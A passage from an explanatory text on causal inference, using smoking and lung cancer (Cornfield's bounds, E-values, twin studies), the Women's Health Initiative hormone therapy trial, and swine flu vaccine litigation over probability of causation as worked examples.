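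The genotype could not explain why lung cancer had become so much more common, because a population's genes hardly change in fifty years. Fisher admitted this but argued that smoking couldn't explain the increase either, because women's smoking had increased much more than men's, yet lung cancer was increasing faster in men. He did not account for how much later smoking had become common among women. In an American survey of 1955, 67.5 percent of women had never smoked, compared with 22.9 percent of men. If cigarettes take decades to cause cancer, most of the effect on women was still to come. Lung cancer in women did later rise steeply.

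### How common the hidden factor would have to be

Cornfield and his colleagues took up Fisher's hypothesis in 1959 and asked how strong the hidden factor would have to be. Suppose that smoking does nothing and that some factor F is responsible for the whole difference. Let p₁ be the share of smokers who have F, and p₀ the share of non-smokers who have it. Let F multiply the risk of lung cancer by k. If the risk without F is r, then

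risk among smokers = r × [1 + (k − 1)p₁]

risk among non-smokers = r × [1 + (k − 1)p₀]

The relative risk that researchers will observe is the first line divided by the second:

RR = [1 + (k − 1)p₁] / [1 + (k − 1)p₀]

This fraction is less than p₁/p₀ whenever F is more common among smokers. Multiplying the top of the fraction by p₀ and the bottom by p₁ gives p₀ + (k − 1)p₀p₁ and p₁ + (k − 1)p₀p₁, and the second is larger because p₁ is larger than p₀. So if smokers have nine times the risk, F must be more than nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers. Since no more than 100 percent of smokers can have F, fewer than one in nine non-smokers can have it.

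The factor must also multiply the risk of cancer by at least nine. The top of the fraction is at most k, which it reaches if every smoker has F, and the bottom is at least 1, so the fraction can't exceed k.

Even a factor that barely misses the requirement fails, however dangerous it is. Suppose that 90 percent of smokers have F and 10 percent of non-smokers do, so that it is exactly nine times as common among smokers:

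| F multiplies the risk of lung cancer by | Relative risk that smokers would seem to have |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 4.8 |
| 100 | 8.3 |
| 1,000 | 8.9 |

Zwahlen reports a relative risk of about 60 for the heaviest smokers. A hidden factor could explain this only if it were more than 60 times as common among them as among non-smokers, and nobody could suggest a plausible candidate. In *Smoking and lung cancer*, Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues concluded that the excess risk was too great to come from an indirect association with some other characteristic.

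Their argument works without listing or measuring every possible confounder. It also explains why epidemiologists care so much about relative risk. If smokers had only 1.3 times the risk, a factor present in 39 percent of smokers and 26 percent of non-smokers could account for the whole difference, provided it raised the risk of lung cancer enough.

### The E-value

Cornfield's two conditions are necessary but not sufficient. A factor that is ten times as common among smokers and multiplies the risk by ten meets both, but it doesn't produce a relative risk of nine. To find out how much it can produce, take the most favourable case for the confounder, in which every smoker has it. Let A be how many times as common it is among smokers, so that the share of non-smokers who have it is 1/A. Cornfield's formula then becomes

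B = A × k / (A + k − 1)

If A and k are both 10, the largest relative risk that such a factor can produce by itself is B = 100/19, or about 5.3. In *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, Ding and VanderWeele (2015) prove that the same limit holds for any confounder or set of confounders, including those with more than two values, if A and k are the largest ratios between any of its categories. They apply the limit to Hammond and Horn's relative risk of 10.73. If A and k are both 10.73, B is 5.63, so smoking must still multiply the risk by at least 10.73/5.63, or 1.91.

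VanderWeele and Ding (2017), in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, reduce this to one number by supposing that the two links are equally strong. If both equal E, then E²/(2E − 1) must be at least as large as the observed relative risk. Solving for the smallest such E gives the *E-value*:

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a relative risk of 9, this is 9 + √72, or about 17.5. A confounder linked equally strongly to smoking and lung cancer could therefore explain away the association only if it were at least 17.5 times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers and multiplied the risk of lung cancer by at least 17.5. If one link is weaker, the other must be stronger.

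Most findings in epidemiology are much less secure. In one study, babies fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as babies fed only breast milk, which gives an E-value of about 7.3. A reported association between breastfeeding and lower rates of childhood leukaemia has a relative risk of 0.8 and an E-value of only 1.8. (When the relative risk is below 1, the formula uses its inverse.) VanderWeele and Ding consider the evidence of a causal effect much weaker for leukaemia, even though that association is very unlikely to be due to chance.

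### How the number misleads

VanderWeele and Ding warn that how reassuring an E-value is depends on context. An E-value measures how strong the confounding left after adjustment would have to be to explain away an association, so the same value is more reassuring in a study that adjusted for income, education and occupation than in one that adjusted only for education. It also does not account for other sources of error, such as bad records or patients who drop out.

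The critics' deeper complaints seem to contradict one another. John Ioannidis and colleagues worry that a high E-value gives false assurance, because dozens of weak confounders could add up to a strong one. Sander Greenland worries that a low E-value causes needless alarm, because adjusting for known confounders, such as age, may remove much of the influence of unknown ones. Richard MacLehose and colleagues go further, calling worry about wholly unsuspected confounders "unwarranted paranoia", since such confounders have rarely overturned a plausible finding.

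Ioannidis's worry applies even to smoking. Suppose that smoking has no effect on lung cancer, but that eighteen independent factors each affect 45 percent of smokers and 25 percent of non-smokers, and that each multiplies the risk of lung cancer by 1.8. Any one of them alone would produce a relative risk of only 1.36/1.20, or about 1.13. Together they would produce (1.36/1.20)¹⁸, or about 9.5, even though none of them is nearly as strong as 17.5.

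This is consistent with Ding and VanderWeele's theorem, which concerns the whole set of confounders. People with all eighteen factors are about 39,000 times as common among smokers as among non-smokers, and have about 39,000 times the cancer risk of people with none. The figure of 17.5 applies to the confounders taken together, so no single factor has to be that strong. To dismiss the eighteen factors, we have to judge it unlikely that so many independent causes of lung cancer are more common among smokers, with no protective factors to offset them, and have escaped notice. That judgement seems safe, but it doesn't follow from the formula. Costa (2026), in *A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis*, makes the related complaint that a threshold doesn't measure how plausible it is that a strong enough confounder exists.

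Sjölander and Greenland (2022), in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?*, answer their title's question with "Both and neither!" They used data on 288,253 Swedish cancer patients to study whether anti-inflammatory drugs were associated with later psychiatric diagnoses. To have a known truth for comparison, they assumed that the 14 confounders in the data were the only ones. The relative risk was 1.24 without adjustment and 1.15 with full adjustment, so the confounders together had distorted the result by only 7 percent. The E-value for 1.24 is 1.79, while the actual links had strengths of about 10 and 261 by Ding and VanderWeele's definitions. Confounding that strong could have explained away the whole association, yet most of it remained. The definitions use the most extreme combinations of characteristics, which may describe hardly anyone.

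Researchers also use E-values selectively. Blum, Tan and Ioannidis (2020) reviewed 87 papers containing 516 E-values. Few of the papers concluded that confounding threatened their results, and the E-values in those few were similar in size to those in the rest. A defence of the measure, *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, accepts that investigators may be reporting it mainly when it is large, and recommends that journals require some analysis of this kind.

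### What twins and genes showed later

If genotype alone is responsible, as Fisher hypothesized, identical twins should have the same risk of lung cancer even when one smokes and the other doesn't. Finding enough such pairs took decades, because identical twins usually have similar smoking habits, as Fisher had shown, and lung cancer is rare.

Hjelmborg and colleagues (2017), in *Lung cancer, genetic predisposition and smoking*, followed about 115,000 Nordic twins for a median of 28.5 years. In identical pairs where only one twin had ever smoked, the smokers' rate of lung cancer was 5.4 times the non-smokers'. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.1 to 14.0, but even the lower end is well above 1.

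The ratio was 5.0 in fraternal pairs. If genes explained much of the association, the ratio should have been clearly smaller in identical twins, who share all their genes, but it wasn't. Comparing twins with each other also largely removes the influence of family income and the parents' habits. Something that happened to only one twin, such as a job in a dusty factory, might still have led to both smoking and cancer.

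Fisher was partly right about the genes. In 2008, several research groups found that variants in a region of chromosome 15 are associated with both heavier smoking and lung cancer. The region contains genes for receptors that respond to nicotine. But each copy of the main variant raises the risk of lung cancer by only about 30 percent. Even if a variant were 1.8 times as common among smokers and multiplied the risk by 1.8, it could produce a relative risk of at most 1.25.

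### Hill's viewpoints

In a 1965 address, *The Environment and Disease*, Hill described nine "viewpoints" from which to examine an association before calling it causal. The first, as the statistician Milo Schield notes, is the strength of the association. The next three are whether different studies agree, whether the exposure is linked with a specific disease, and whether it comes before the disease. Hill also asks whether the disease becomes more common as the exposure increases, and whether a causal link is biologically plausible and fits what else we know about the disease. The last two are whether there is experimental evidence (including whether the disease becomes rarer when people reduce the exposure) and whether similar exposures have similar effects.

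Hill said that none of these nine considerations can settle the question by itself and that none is indispensable. Some hardly help to rule out a confounder. Fisher's genotype, for instance, might also produce an increase with dose. Timing matters more for Fisher's other idea, that cancer leads to smoking. Hill's main question was whether some other explanation of all the facts together was equally likely or more likely.

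Cornfield and his colleagues had already argued much like this. Zwahlen describes their method as an informal use of the Bayes factor, the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under another. Suppose you start out 20 percent confident that smoking causes lung cancer and 80 percent confident in Fisher's genotype, so the odds are 1 to 4. You then learn three facts, each five times as probable if smoking is the cause. If the facts are independent under both hypotheses, the odds become 5 × 5 × 5 to 4, or about 31 to 1, and your confidence that smoking is the cause rises to 97 percent.

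Fisher's objection about dose and quitting was, in effect, that we can't multiply like this. If the three facts are one fact in different forms, the odds are only 5 to 4, or 56 percent confidence, which passes a threshold of 51 percent but not one of 80 percent. A new kind of evidence, such as a study of twins with different smoking habits, can therefore add more than another survey of the same kind.

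### Different causes, same data

However many surveys researchers do, some rival explanation will fit the data equally well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's pair of equation systems, which the first section gave in letters, shows this when we apply it to smoking. Let X be a gene that researchers have measured, Y how much a person smokes, and Z the person's liability to lung cancer. U and V stand for everything else that affects smoking and cancer, respectively. With invented numbers, the hypothesis that smoking causes cancer might be:

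Y = X + U

Z = X + 2Y + V

Replacing Y in the second equation with X + U gives a rival system:

Y = X + U

Z = 3X + W, where W = 2U + V

A person with X = 1, U = 1 and V = 0 smokes 2 units and has a liability of 5 in both systems, and the systems also give the same values for everyone else. But if an intervention reduces this person's smoking by one unit, the first system predicts that the liability will fall to 3, and the second predicts that it will stay at 5. The second system is a simple version of Fisher's hypothesis, because W contains U, so the causes of smoking other than X also make people liable to cancer.

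Measuring another variable can sometimes help show whether smoking causes lung cancer or a hidden disposition causes both. Suppose taxes make cigarettes more expensive in some towns than in others. People who smoke twenty a day at the high price are probably more strongly disposed to smoke than people who smoke twenty a day at the low price. If that disposition also caused lung cancer, then among people who smoke the same amount, those in the high-tax towns would have more of it. If researchers found no such difference, but found less smoking and less lung cancer overall in the high-tax towns, they could infer that smoking causes lung cancer and that no hidden disposition is confounding the result.

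This inference assumes *faithfulness*, which means that when two variables are statistically independent, the reason is the causal structure and not an exact cancellation. The result would look the same if the disposition to smoke did cause cancer but the expensive towns also had cleaner air, which prevented exactly as many cases. Hesslow's example of the contraceptive pill violates faithfulness in this way when the pill's two effects on thrombosis cancel.

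An exact cancellation would be a remarkable coincidence, so the assumption seems reasonable. But as with the pill, an approximate cancellation is enough to mislead researchers with a limited sample.

*Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference* (James Robins, Richard Scheines and colleagues, 2003) shows how much this matters. Assuming faithfulness, some methods will eventually give the right answer as the sample grows, even if there may be hidden confounders. But for any sample size, some pairs of causal structures imply different effects and yet are practically impossible to tell apart with that many people, so no sample size fixed in advance can guarantee a small chance of error. For a randomised trial, researchers can calculate a large enough sample beforehand, as with pill C. They can do the same for observational data if they also assume that there are no near-cancellations, but that is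 a much stronger assumption than faithfulness.

Cornfield's argument starts from the very large association between smoking and lung cancer and works out what else could produce it. It infers nothing from an independence, so the case against cigarettes doesn't depend on faithfulness. Korteweg had written in 1956 that a mathematical proof that smoking causes lung cancer would never be possible. He thought that before anyone acted, there should be strong signs that smoking was an important cause, and it should be "highly improbable" that something else was the main one. The evidence has met that standard of confidence, although nobody has shown that a confounder strong enough to explain the association is impossible. A single factor of the kind Fisher had in mind would have to be more than nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers, be something other than the genes and upbringing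 that twins share, and have been missed by researchers for some seventy years.

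## Hormone therapy after menopause: what a randomised trial rules out

Nobody could run the decisive experiment on smoking. With hormone therapy, researchers eventually did run one, and it contradicted years of observational studies.

Hormone therapy replaces some of the oestrogen that a woman's body stops making at menopause and relieves symptoms such as hot flushes. Women who have a uterus usually take a second hormone, a progestin, because oestrogen alone can cause cancer of the lining of the uterus. By the early 1990s many doctors thought that the hormones also prevented heart disease. *Randomized Trials Built on Sand* cites a 1998 pooled analysis of the observational studies, in which the relative risk of coronary heart disease was 0.66 for women who took both hormones.

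### What the nurses reported

Much of the evidence came from the Nurses' Health Study. In 1976, 121,700 American nurses aged 30 to 55 filled in a questionnaire about their health and hormone use, and the researchers sent them a new one every two years. After ten years, *Postmenopausal estrogen therapy and cardiovascular disease* reported on 48,470 nurses who had passed menopause. Those taking oestrogen had 0.56 times the risk of a heart attack or coronary death (95 percent confidence interval 0.40 to 0.80).

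Grodstein, Manson and colleagues (2000), in *A Prospective, Observational Study of Postmenopausal Hormone Therapy*, extended the follow-up to 20 years and 70,533 women. Adjusting only for age, they found a relative risk of 0.54 for women currently taking any hormones. It rose to 0.61 when they also adjusted for weight, smoking and other risk factors, mainly because the women on hormones were leaner and smoked less. Adjusting for diet, vitamins, aspirin and exercise as well raised it to 0.64. The estimate for oestrogen with progestin was also 0.64 (0.49 to 0.85).

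This association is much weaker than the one between smoking and lung cancer. A relative risk of 0.64 has an E-value of 2.5, compared with about 17.5 for a relative risk of nine. A remaining confounder linked to both hormone use and heart disease, by a factor of 2.5 each, could therefore have produced the whole difference.

### The trial

The Women's Health Initiative, a large American research programme, tested the combined treatment between 1993 and 2002. *Risks and Benefits of Estrogen Plus Progestin in Healthy Postmenopausal Women* (Rossouw, Anderson and colleagues, 2002) reports that 40 clinics recruited 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 who had a uterus. A computer randomly assigned 8,506 of them to a daily tablet of oestrogen and progestin, and 8,102 to a placebo. The trial was planned to last 8.5 years, but its safety monitoring board recommended stopping after the women had been followed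 for an average of 5.2 years, because the result for breast cancer had crossed a limit set in advance and the overall harms exceeded the benefits.

| Outcome | Cases on hormones | Cases on placebo | Hazard ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary heart disease | 164 | 122 | 1.29 (1.02–1.63) |
| Stroke | 127 | 85 | 1.41 (1.07–1.85) |
| Blood clot in the lung | 70 | 31 | 2.13 (1.39–3.25) |
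| Invasive breast cancer | 166 | 124 | 1.26 (1.00–1.59) |
| Colorectal cancer | 45 | 67 | 0.63 (0.43–0.92) |
| Hip fracture | 44 | 62 | 0.66 (0.45–0.98) |
| Death from any cause | 231 | 218 | 0.98 (0.82–1.18) |

A hazard ratio is similar to a relative risk but also accounts for when events happen. The added risk for any one woman was small, at about 7 extra cases of coronary heart disease per 10,000 women taking the hormones for a year.

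The final results were slightly less alarming. Manson, Hsia and colleagues (2003), in *Estrogen plus Progestin and the Risk of Coronary Heart Disease*, found 188 coronary cases in the hormone group and 147 in the placebo group, a hazard ratio of 1.24 (confidence interval 1.00 to 1.54). The interval widens to 0.97 to 1.60 after adjusting for the board's repeated looks at the data. So the trial gives only moderate evidence that the hormones harm the heart, but very strong evidence that they did not reduce these women's heart disease by a third or more.

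Doctors had expected a benefit partly because oestrogen improves cholesterol levels, and in the trial "bad" LDL cholesterol did fall, by 12.7 percent relative to placebo. Like the contraceptive pill in Hesslow's example, the hormones may have opposing effects on the same disease, perhaps preventing some heart attacks by lowering cholesterol and causing others through blood clots.

### How a random assignment resembles an intervention

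In the trial, the intervention is the computer's assignment, X is whether a woman takes the hormones, and Y is whether she develops heart disease. Each of Woodward's four conditions corresponds to something the researchers did:

| Condition | What the researchers did | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| M1: only the assignment determines who takes hormones | Supplied the tablets, and had women already on hormones stop for three months first | Women stop taking the tablets or get hormones elsewhere |
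| M2: the assignment affects the heart only through the hormones | Used a matching placebo, and kept the assignments from the doctors who classified the illnesses | Women or their doctors work out who is on hormones |
| M3: nothing that affects the heart also affects the assignment | Let a computer assign the women at random | Staff override the computer |
| M4: the assignment is independent of the heart's other causes | Relied on the same random procedure, with large groups | Chance leaves the groups unequal |

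Randomisation is most valuable for M3. A nurse's income, education and concern for her health may influence whether she chooses to take hormones, but in a trial the treatment is assigned by a computer's random numbers, which none of these can influence. Researchers don't need to know what the confounders are. Only something that controlled the randomiser, such as a demon, could still connect these confounders with the assignment.

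M2 is harder to maintain. The hormones often cause vaginal bleeding, and to manage this and other problems, the clinics' gynaecologists learned the assignments of 3,444 women on hormones (40 percent of that group) and 548 on placebo (7 percent). These gynaecologists had no part in classifying the illnesses, but a woman who bled could guess what she was taking. If women who suspected they were on hormones were quicker to report chest pain, doctors would have detected more of their mild heart attacks, and most of the excess did consist of nonfatal heart attacks. But quicker reporting should also have led to more hospital admissions for angina (chest pain from narrowed arteries). There were 172 such admissions on hormones and 195 on placebo, so faulty blinding probably explains little of the excess.

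### Women who stopped taking the tablets

M1 failed for many participants. During the trial, 42 percent of the hormone group and 38 percent of the placebo group stopped taking their tablets at some point. By the sixth year, 10.7 percent of the placebo group had started hormones through their own doctors.

The researchers nevertheless compared the women by their original assignments, whatever they actually took, which is called an *intention-to-treat* analysis. In this analysis, the assignment serves as a soft intervention, like the nudges to the barometer's needle. The researchers checked whether heart disease correlated with the random assignment rather than with tablet-taking, which was not random.

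The price is that the effect looks smaller. Suppose hormones raise the yearly risk from 30 to 40 in 10,000, a relative risk of 1.33. If 60 percent of the hormone group and 10 percent of the placebo group take them, and these women are otherwise typical, the rates will be:

Hormone group: 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 30 = 36

Placebo group: 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 30 = 31

The relative risk is then only 36/31, or 1.16. This is a serious drawback in a study of a drug's safety, because a harmful drug can look almost harmless if enough people stop taking it.

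Manson and colleagues therefore did a second analysis, in which they stopped counting a woman's results six months after she stopped following her assignment. The hazard ratio rose to 1.50 (1.14 to 1.97). They advised caution because this brings back the problem randomisation was meant to solve. Women who take a tablet every day for years may differ from those who give up, and those who persist with hormones may differ from those who persist with a placebo. Prentice (2008), in *Data Analysis Methods and the Reliability of Analytic Epidemiologic Research*, notes that only the intention-to-treat comparison is sure to start from comparable groups. Estimating the effect of the drug itself, rather than of being assigned to it, needs more assumptions.

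### Why the nurses on hormones had less heart disease

Confounding is an obvious possible explanation. The nurses on hormones were healthier in the ways that Grodstein and colleagues measured, and they may also have been healthier in unmeasured ways, or richer. Their shared occupation removes some differences in income, but income itself isn't among the listed adjustment factors.

Yet a general health advantage should also have protected these women from strokes, since smoking and high blood pressure promote both heart disease and stroke. It didn't seem to, because the nurses on oestrogen and progestin had 1.45 times the risk of stroke, almost exactly what the trial later found. Bhupathiraju, Grodstein and colleagues (2016) add in *Exogenous Hormone Use* that the study and the trial also agreed closely on breast cancer and hip fractures. Better general health therefore doesn't seem to be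 the whole explanation, though a confounder could still have affected heart disease specifically.

Another possibility is that the nurses' study missed the most dangerous period. In the trial's first year, there were 43 coronary cases among women on hormones and 23 among women on placebo. If a nurse returned a questionnaire in January, started hormones in March and had a heart attack in June, the researchers would count her as a non-user, because they classified her by her January answer. Most of the women they counted as current users had been taking hormones for some time, so they had already got through the early months without a heart attack.

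Over the whole trial, the rate of coronary disease was 37.2 per 10,000 women a year on hormones and 29.5 on placebo, a ratio of 1.26. Without the first year, the rates were 34.0 and 29.8, a ratio of 1.14. Missing the early cases would therefore hide about half of the excess, but it would not produce a relative risk of 0.64. Continuing users are also selected in another way, because women who feel ill may stop taking hormones.

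The Women's Health Initiative also followed women who chose whether to take hormones. At first, they too seemed to do much better on hormones than the women in the trial. According to Prentice, the two estimates for coronary disease became close once the researchers compared women who had taken hormones for the same length of time. A gap of about 10 percent remained for coronary disease and about 30 percent for stroke, which suggests that the stroke estimate was still somewhat confounded.

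The women also differed in age. Most of the nurses who took hormones started near menopause, while the women in the trial were 63 on average. According to the *timing hypothesis*, oestrogen protects arteries that are still fairly healthy but does not help, or even does harm, once they are diseased. The nurses' data support this, since hormones seemed to protect only women who started within about four years of menopause. But Rossouw and colleagues found no notable difference between age groups in the effect on heart disease.

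### Analysing the nurses' records like a trial

Hernán, Alonso and colleagues (2008), in *Observational studies analyzed like randomized experiments*, reanalysed the nurses' records using a different comparison. They treated each two-year period as the start of a new trial. Among the women who would have been eligible for the real trial, they compared those who began oestrogen and progestin during that period with those who did not. As in an intention-to-treat analysis, they kept each woman in her original group even if she later started or stopped treatment. The same woman could be a non-starter in several of these trials and a starter in a later one.

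| Comparison | Hazard ratio for coronary heart disease (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| First two years | 1.42 (0.92–2.20) |
| Whole follow-up | 0.96 (0.78–1.18) |
| Women within ten years of menopause | 0.84 (0.61–1.14) |
| Other women | 1.12 (0.84–1.48) |

Most of the apparent protection disappeared, and the results showed a possible early harm. Hernán and colleagues concluded that differences in time since menopause and length of follow-up could largely explain why their estimates still differed from the trial's.

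They also used inverse probability weighting to estimate the effect of staying on the treatment. If only half of the women with given characteristics keep to their first choice, each one who does is counted twice, to stand in for one who did not. The hazard ratio for the whole follow-up was almost unchanged at 0.98. For women within ten years of menopause it fell to 0.54, but the interval, from 0.19 to 1.51, is compatible with either a large benefit or a substantial harm.

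The reanalysis is good evidence that the way researchers had classified the nurses caused much of the conflict, but weaker evidence that observational studies can replace trials. The weighting works only if the researchers have measured whatever makes women stop treatment, and the main comparison still assumes that starters and non-starters are alike after adjustment. Hernán and colleagues also knew the trial's results, and Prentice wonders whether anyone would have identified the early risk of heart disease without the trial.

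### Does randomisation balance the groups?

The philosopher John Worrall has argued that randomisation does not make the two groups alike in everything except the treatment. If researchers repeated the assignment indefinitely, each hidden factor would be equally common in both groups on average. But they assign people only once, and countless factors might affect the outcome, so some of those factors will almost certainly be more common in one group than in the other.

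The researchers could see an imbalance between the two groups in the hormone trial. Before it began, 1.1 percent of the hormone group and 1.5 percent of the placebo group had had a procedure to reopen or bypass a coronary artery. Chance would produce a difference at least that large about 4 percent of the time. But the researchers made 26 such comparisons, and chance alone should produce about one result like that, so the imbalance is not a sign that the randomisation was faulty.

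The imbalance mattered little. Women with a previous procedure or heart attack developed coronary disease nearly six times as often as the others, but the shortage of such women in the hormone group would lower its rate by only about 2 percent, making the hormones look safer than they were. Manson and colleagues still adjusted for the imbalance.

Statisticians such as Stephen Senn agree that unseen factors are never perfectly balanced between the groups, but say that a trial doesn't need them to be, because the stated margin of error already allows for chance imbalance. Suppose the hormones have no effect on the heart. The 335 women who developed coronary disease would then have done so in either group. Genes, diet and every unknown cause influence which women develop the disease, but the computer assigns those women to the groups at random. On average, about 172 of them would be in the hormone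 group, which is slightly larger. In about 4 percent of random assignments, 188 or more would be in that group, as they were in the trial.

This calculation doesn't require a list of the hidden causes, and it is the same however many there are. That seems to answer the argument from countless factors, because they can distort the result only through their combined influence on who falls ill. A 4 percent chance isn't low enough to exclude luck as the source of the extra heart disease. But we can safely conclude that the hormones didn't reduce the hazard to 0.64 times its normal level, because if they had, chance would have produced a result as bad as 1.24 less than once in a million trials.

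Worrall is still right that a low error rate over many trials doesn't guarantee that any particular trial is balanced. The dispute is partly about how to read M4, because the computer's procedure is independent of every cause of heart disease even if the groups it produced on one occasion are not quite alike. Both sides can agree that researchers should adjust for any important imbalance they find, even though it arose by chance.

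Angus Deaton and Nancy Cartwright argued in 2018 that the usual margins of error can be unreliable when a few extreme cases dominate an average. That could happen in a trial that measures medical spending, where one patient may cost as much as a thousand others. It is less of a concern here because each woman counts as either one case or none. These margins also don't account for problems after the assignment, such as women dropping out or guessing what they are taking.

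### From the women in the trial to other women

Cartwright has long stressed that a trial directly supports a conclusion only about the people who took part. To apply the result elsewhere, we need reasons to think that whatever made the treatment work, or fail, is also present there. Randomisation doesn't supply those reasons. She and Deaton add that a trial estimates an average effect, which will change if the mix of people changes.

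The trial left many possible uses of hormone therapy untested. Rossouw and colleagues tested only one tablet and warned that other doses, other hormones and skin patches might have different effects. They also did not study short-term treatment of symptoms. *There's new guidance on menopause symptoms like hot flashes* (Ungar, 2026) reports a growing consensus that women should get treatment for such symptoms rather than simply endure them. That consensus is compatible with the finding that the tablet doesn't prevent heart disease.

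Leaving out the progestin changes the result. In a parallel trial of oestrogen alone, among 10,739 women without a uterus, the hazard ratio for coronary disease was 0.95 (0.79 to 1.15). Roehm (2015), in *A Reappraisal of Women's Health Initiative Estrogen-Alone Trial*, looked at the women who were in their fifties when the trial began. Over 13 years, there was one fewer heart attack for every 76 of them assigned to oestrogen. This fits the timing hypothesis, but Roehm cautions that a subgroup isn't an adequate basis for recommending oestrogen as prevention.

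Trials and observational studies still partly disagree. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of effects of menopausal hormone therapy* (2020) compared 26 trials with 47 observational studies. The observational studies showed fewer heart attacks among women on hormones, with a relative risk of 0.79, while the trials showed more strokes. The women in the trials were older and had more existing illness, so both sets of results may be roughly right, but for different women. Confounding could also explain part of the difference.

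According to Dopico's *The HRT Boomerang* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) introduced boxed warnings, its most severe kind, for menopausal hormones in 2003. In late 2025 it announced that it would cut them back. EconoTimes' *FDA Revises Warning Labels for Three More Menopause Patches* (2026) describes one later step, in which the agency removed statements about cardiovascular disease, breast cancer and probable dementia from the boxed warnings on three oestradiol patches. Warnings about the first two remain elsewhere on the label. The Israeli news site ynet (2026) notes that the FDA made this decision without consulting an advisory committee or presenting evidence.

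One can support this change without doubting the trial, because it tested neither oestradiol nor a patch. For the same reason, the trial can't show that patches are safe. Whether to keep a strong warning without direct evidence depends on how the possible harm of putting women off a helpful treatment compares with that of failing to warn them about a harmful one.

### Causes that experiments can miss

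A trial can also miss a cause. If a drug helps carriers of a gene as much as it harms other patients, a trial with equal numbers of each would show no effect on the average recovery rate.

Frederick Eberhardt has shown that this kind of problem can survive every experiment that fixes the measured variables, alone or together. A simple version of his example uses two switches, A and B, a lamp, and two fair coins hidden in the wall, which a machine tosses before each trial. If nobody touches the switches, A is up when coin 1 lands tails, and B is up when A is up or coin 2 lands heads. The lamp is normally on. There are two possible sets of wiring:

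- **Wiring 1:** the lamp goes off when coin 1 lands heads, B is up, and A doesn't match coin 2 (A is up and the coin is tails, or A is down and the coin is heads).
- **Wiring 2:** the lamp goes off when coin 1 lands heads, B is up, and coin 2 lands heads.

Switch A directly affects the lamp in wiring 1 but not in wiring 2. Yet if an experimenter sets both switches up, the lamp goes off a quarter of the time in both wirings. This happens in wiring 1 when the coins land heads and tails, in that order, and in wiring 2 when both land heads. The lamp also goes off a quarter of the time in both wirings if the experimenter sets A down and B up. The results are also the same for both wirings if the experimenter sets only one switch or just watches.

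Anyone who could see coin 2 would find the difference immediately, so Woodward can still call A a cause of the lamp's behaviour in wiring 1 by including the coins among the variables. But an experimenter who doesn't know about the coins could run every such experiment on the switches and the lamp without finding out which wiring is in the wall. In Eberhardt's version, the probabilities are less extreme, and there is no missing correlation to suggest that something is wrong. The experimenter can then distinguish the two systems with some soft interventions on B, but not with any on A.

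The disguise is perfect only if coin 2 lands heads exactly 50 percent of the time. If it lands heads 60 percent of the time, then with wiring 1 and B held up, the lamp goes off in 20 percent of trials with A up and 30 percent with A down. By the sample-size formula used earlier for pill C, about 290 trials with A in each position should be enough to detect that difference. If the coin lands heads 51 percent of the time, the experimenter will need about 29,000 in each position.

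## Swine flu vaccine in court: causation as more likely than not

Even a perfect trial of hormone therapy couldn't show whether the tablets caused one woman's heart disease. If they caused about 7 of every 37 cases among the women who took them, nobody can say which 7. A court hearing a claim for damages still has to reach a verdict. Lawyers call a general causal claim *general causation* and a claim about a single case *specific causation*. In most civil cases, the person suing (the plaintiff) only has to show that specific causation is more likely than not.

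### From a vaccination campaign to a formula

In the autumn of 1976, the US government tried to vaccinate almost the entire population against swine flu, an effort that the National Academy of Sciences' *The Swine Flu Affair* describes as unprecedented in scale. Doctors soon reported cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome (GBS) among vaccinated people. GBS is a rare disorder in which the immune system attacks the nerves, sometimes causing paralysis. The government halted the campaign after eleven weeks. It later promised to compensate people whose GBS was caused by the vaccine, without requiring proof of negligence, so the lawsuits that followed were largely about causation.

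In *Cook v. United States*, Judge Schwarzer (1982) decided three of these claims together. The evidence came from the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC), which had collected about 500 cases of GBS among vaccinated people and about 500 among the unvaccinated. Schwarzer used an invented example to explain how such figures bear on a single patient. In one week, 50 of every million unvaccinated people develop GBS, and so do 100 of every million people vaccinated nine weeks earlier. Without the vaccine, about 50 of those 100 would still have fallen ill. The vaccine accounts for the other 50, so the chance that it caused any one of the 100 cases is 50 percent.

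In general, let p₁ be the risk among the exposed and p₀ the risk among the unexposed. The share of exposed cases that would not have occurred without the exposure is then

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = 1 − p₀/p₁ = 1 − 1/RR

This is the usual estimate of the *probability of causation*, the probability that an exposed person with the outcome would not have had it without the exposure. It exceeds one half when the relative risk exceeds two, so lawyers speak of a doubling-of-risk rule.

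Lawrence Schonberger and colleagues at the CDC estimated that 0.22 of every million unvaccinated people developed GBS each week. Their rates for vaccinated people, which Schwarzer gives in round figures, lead to these results:

| Week after vaccination | GBS cases per million vaccinated people | Relative risk | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | over 1 | about 5 | about 80% |
| 2 | over 2.5 | about 11 | about 91% |
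| 3 | nearly 3.5 | about 16 | about 94% |
| 4 | just over 1 | about 5 | about 80% |

The relative risk fell below two shortly before the tenth week. The government therefore accepted liability for anyone whose GBS began within ten weeks of vaccination.

### Week thirteen

The three plaintiffs in *Cook* fell ill between 12.5 and 13.5 weeks after vaccination. Very few people became ill that late, and reports of later cases were less complete because doctors had less reason to send them once the campaign had stopped. Dr Bear, an economist who testified for the plaintiffs, estimated that only about 38 percent of the later cases among vaccinated people had reached the CDC. After correcting for this, Bear put the rate 13 to 18 weeks after vaccination at 0.79 cases per million a week, compared with 0.24 among the unvaccinated.

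The government's epidemiologist, Dr Mack, distrusted the correction. Publicity and the prospect of compensation gave vaccinated people with GBS an extra reason to report it. Late cases also tended to be mild, so doctors could more easily confuse them with other disorders. Mack added that other triggers of GBS, such as viral infections, seem to act within a few weeks, so it would be odd for the vaccine's effect to stay level for months.

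Mack also thought that the rate among the unvaccinated was at least 0.31 and probably nearer 0.4. Even if Bear's figure of 0.79 is right, the verdict depends on this number:

| Weekly GBS cases per million unvaccinated people | Relative risk in the late weeks | Probability of causation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 (Bear) | 3.3 | 70% |
| 0.31 (Mack's minimum) | 2.5 | 61% |
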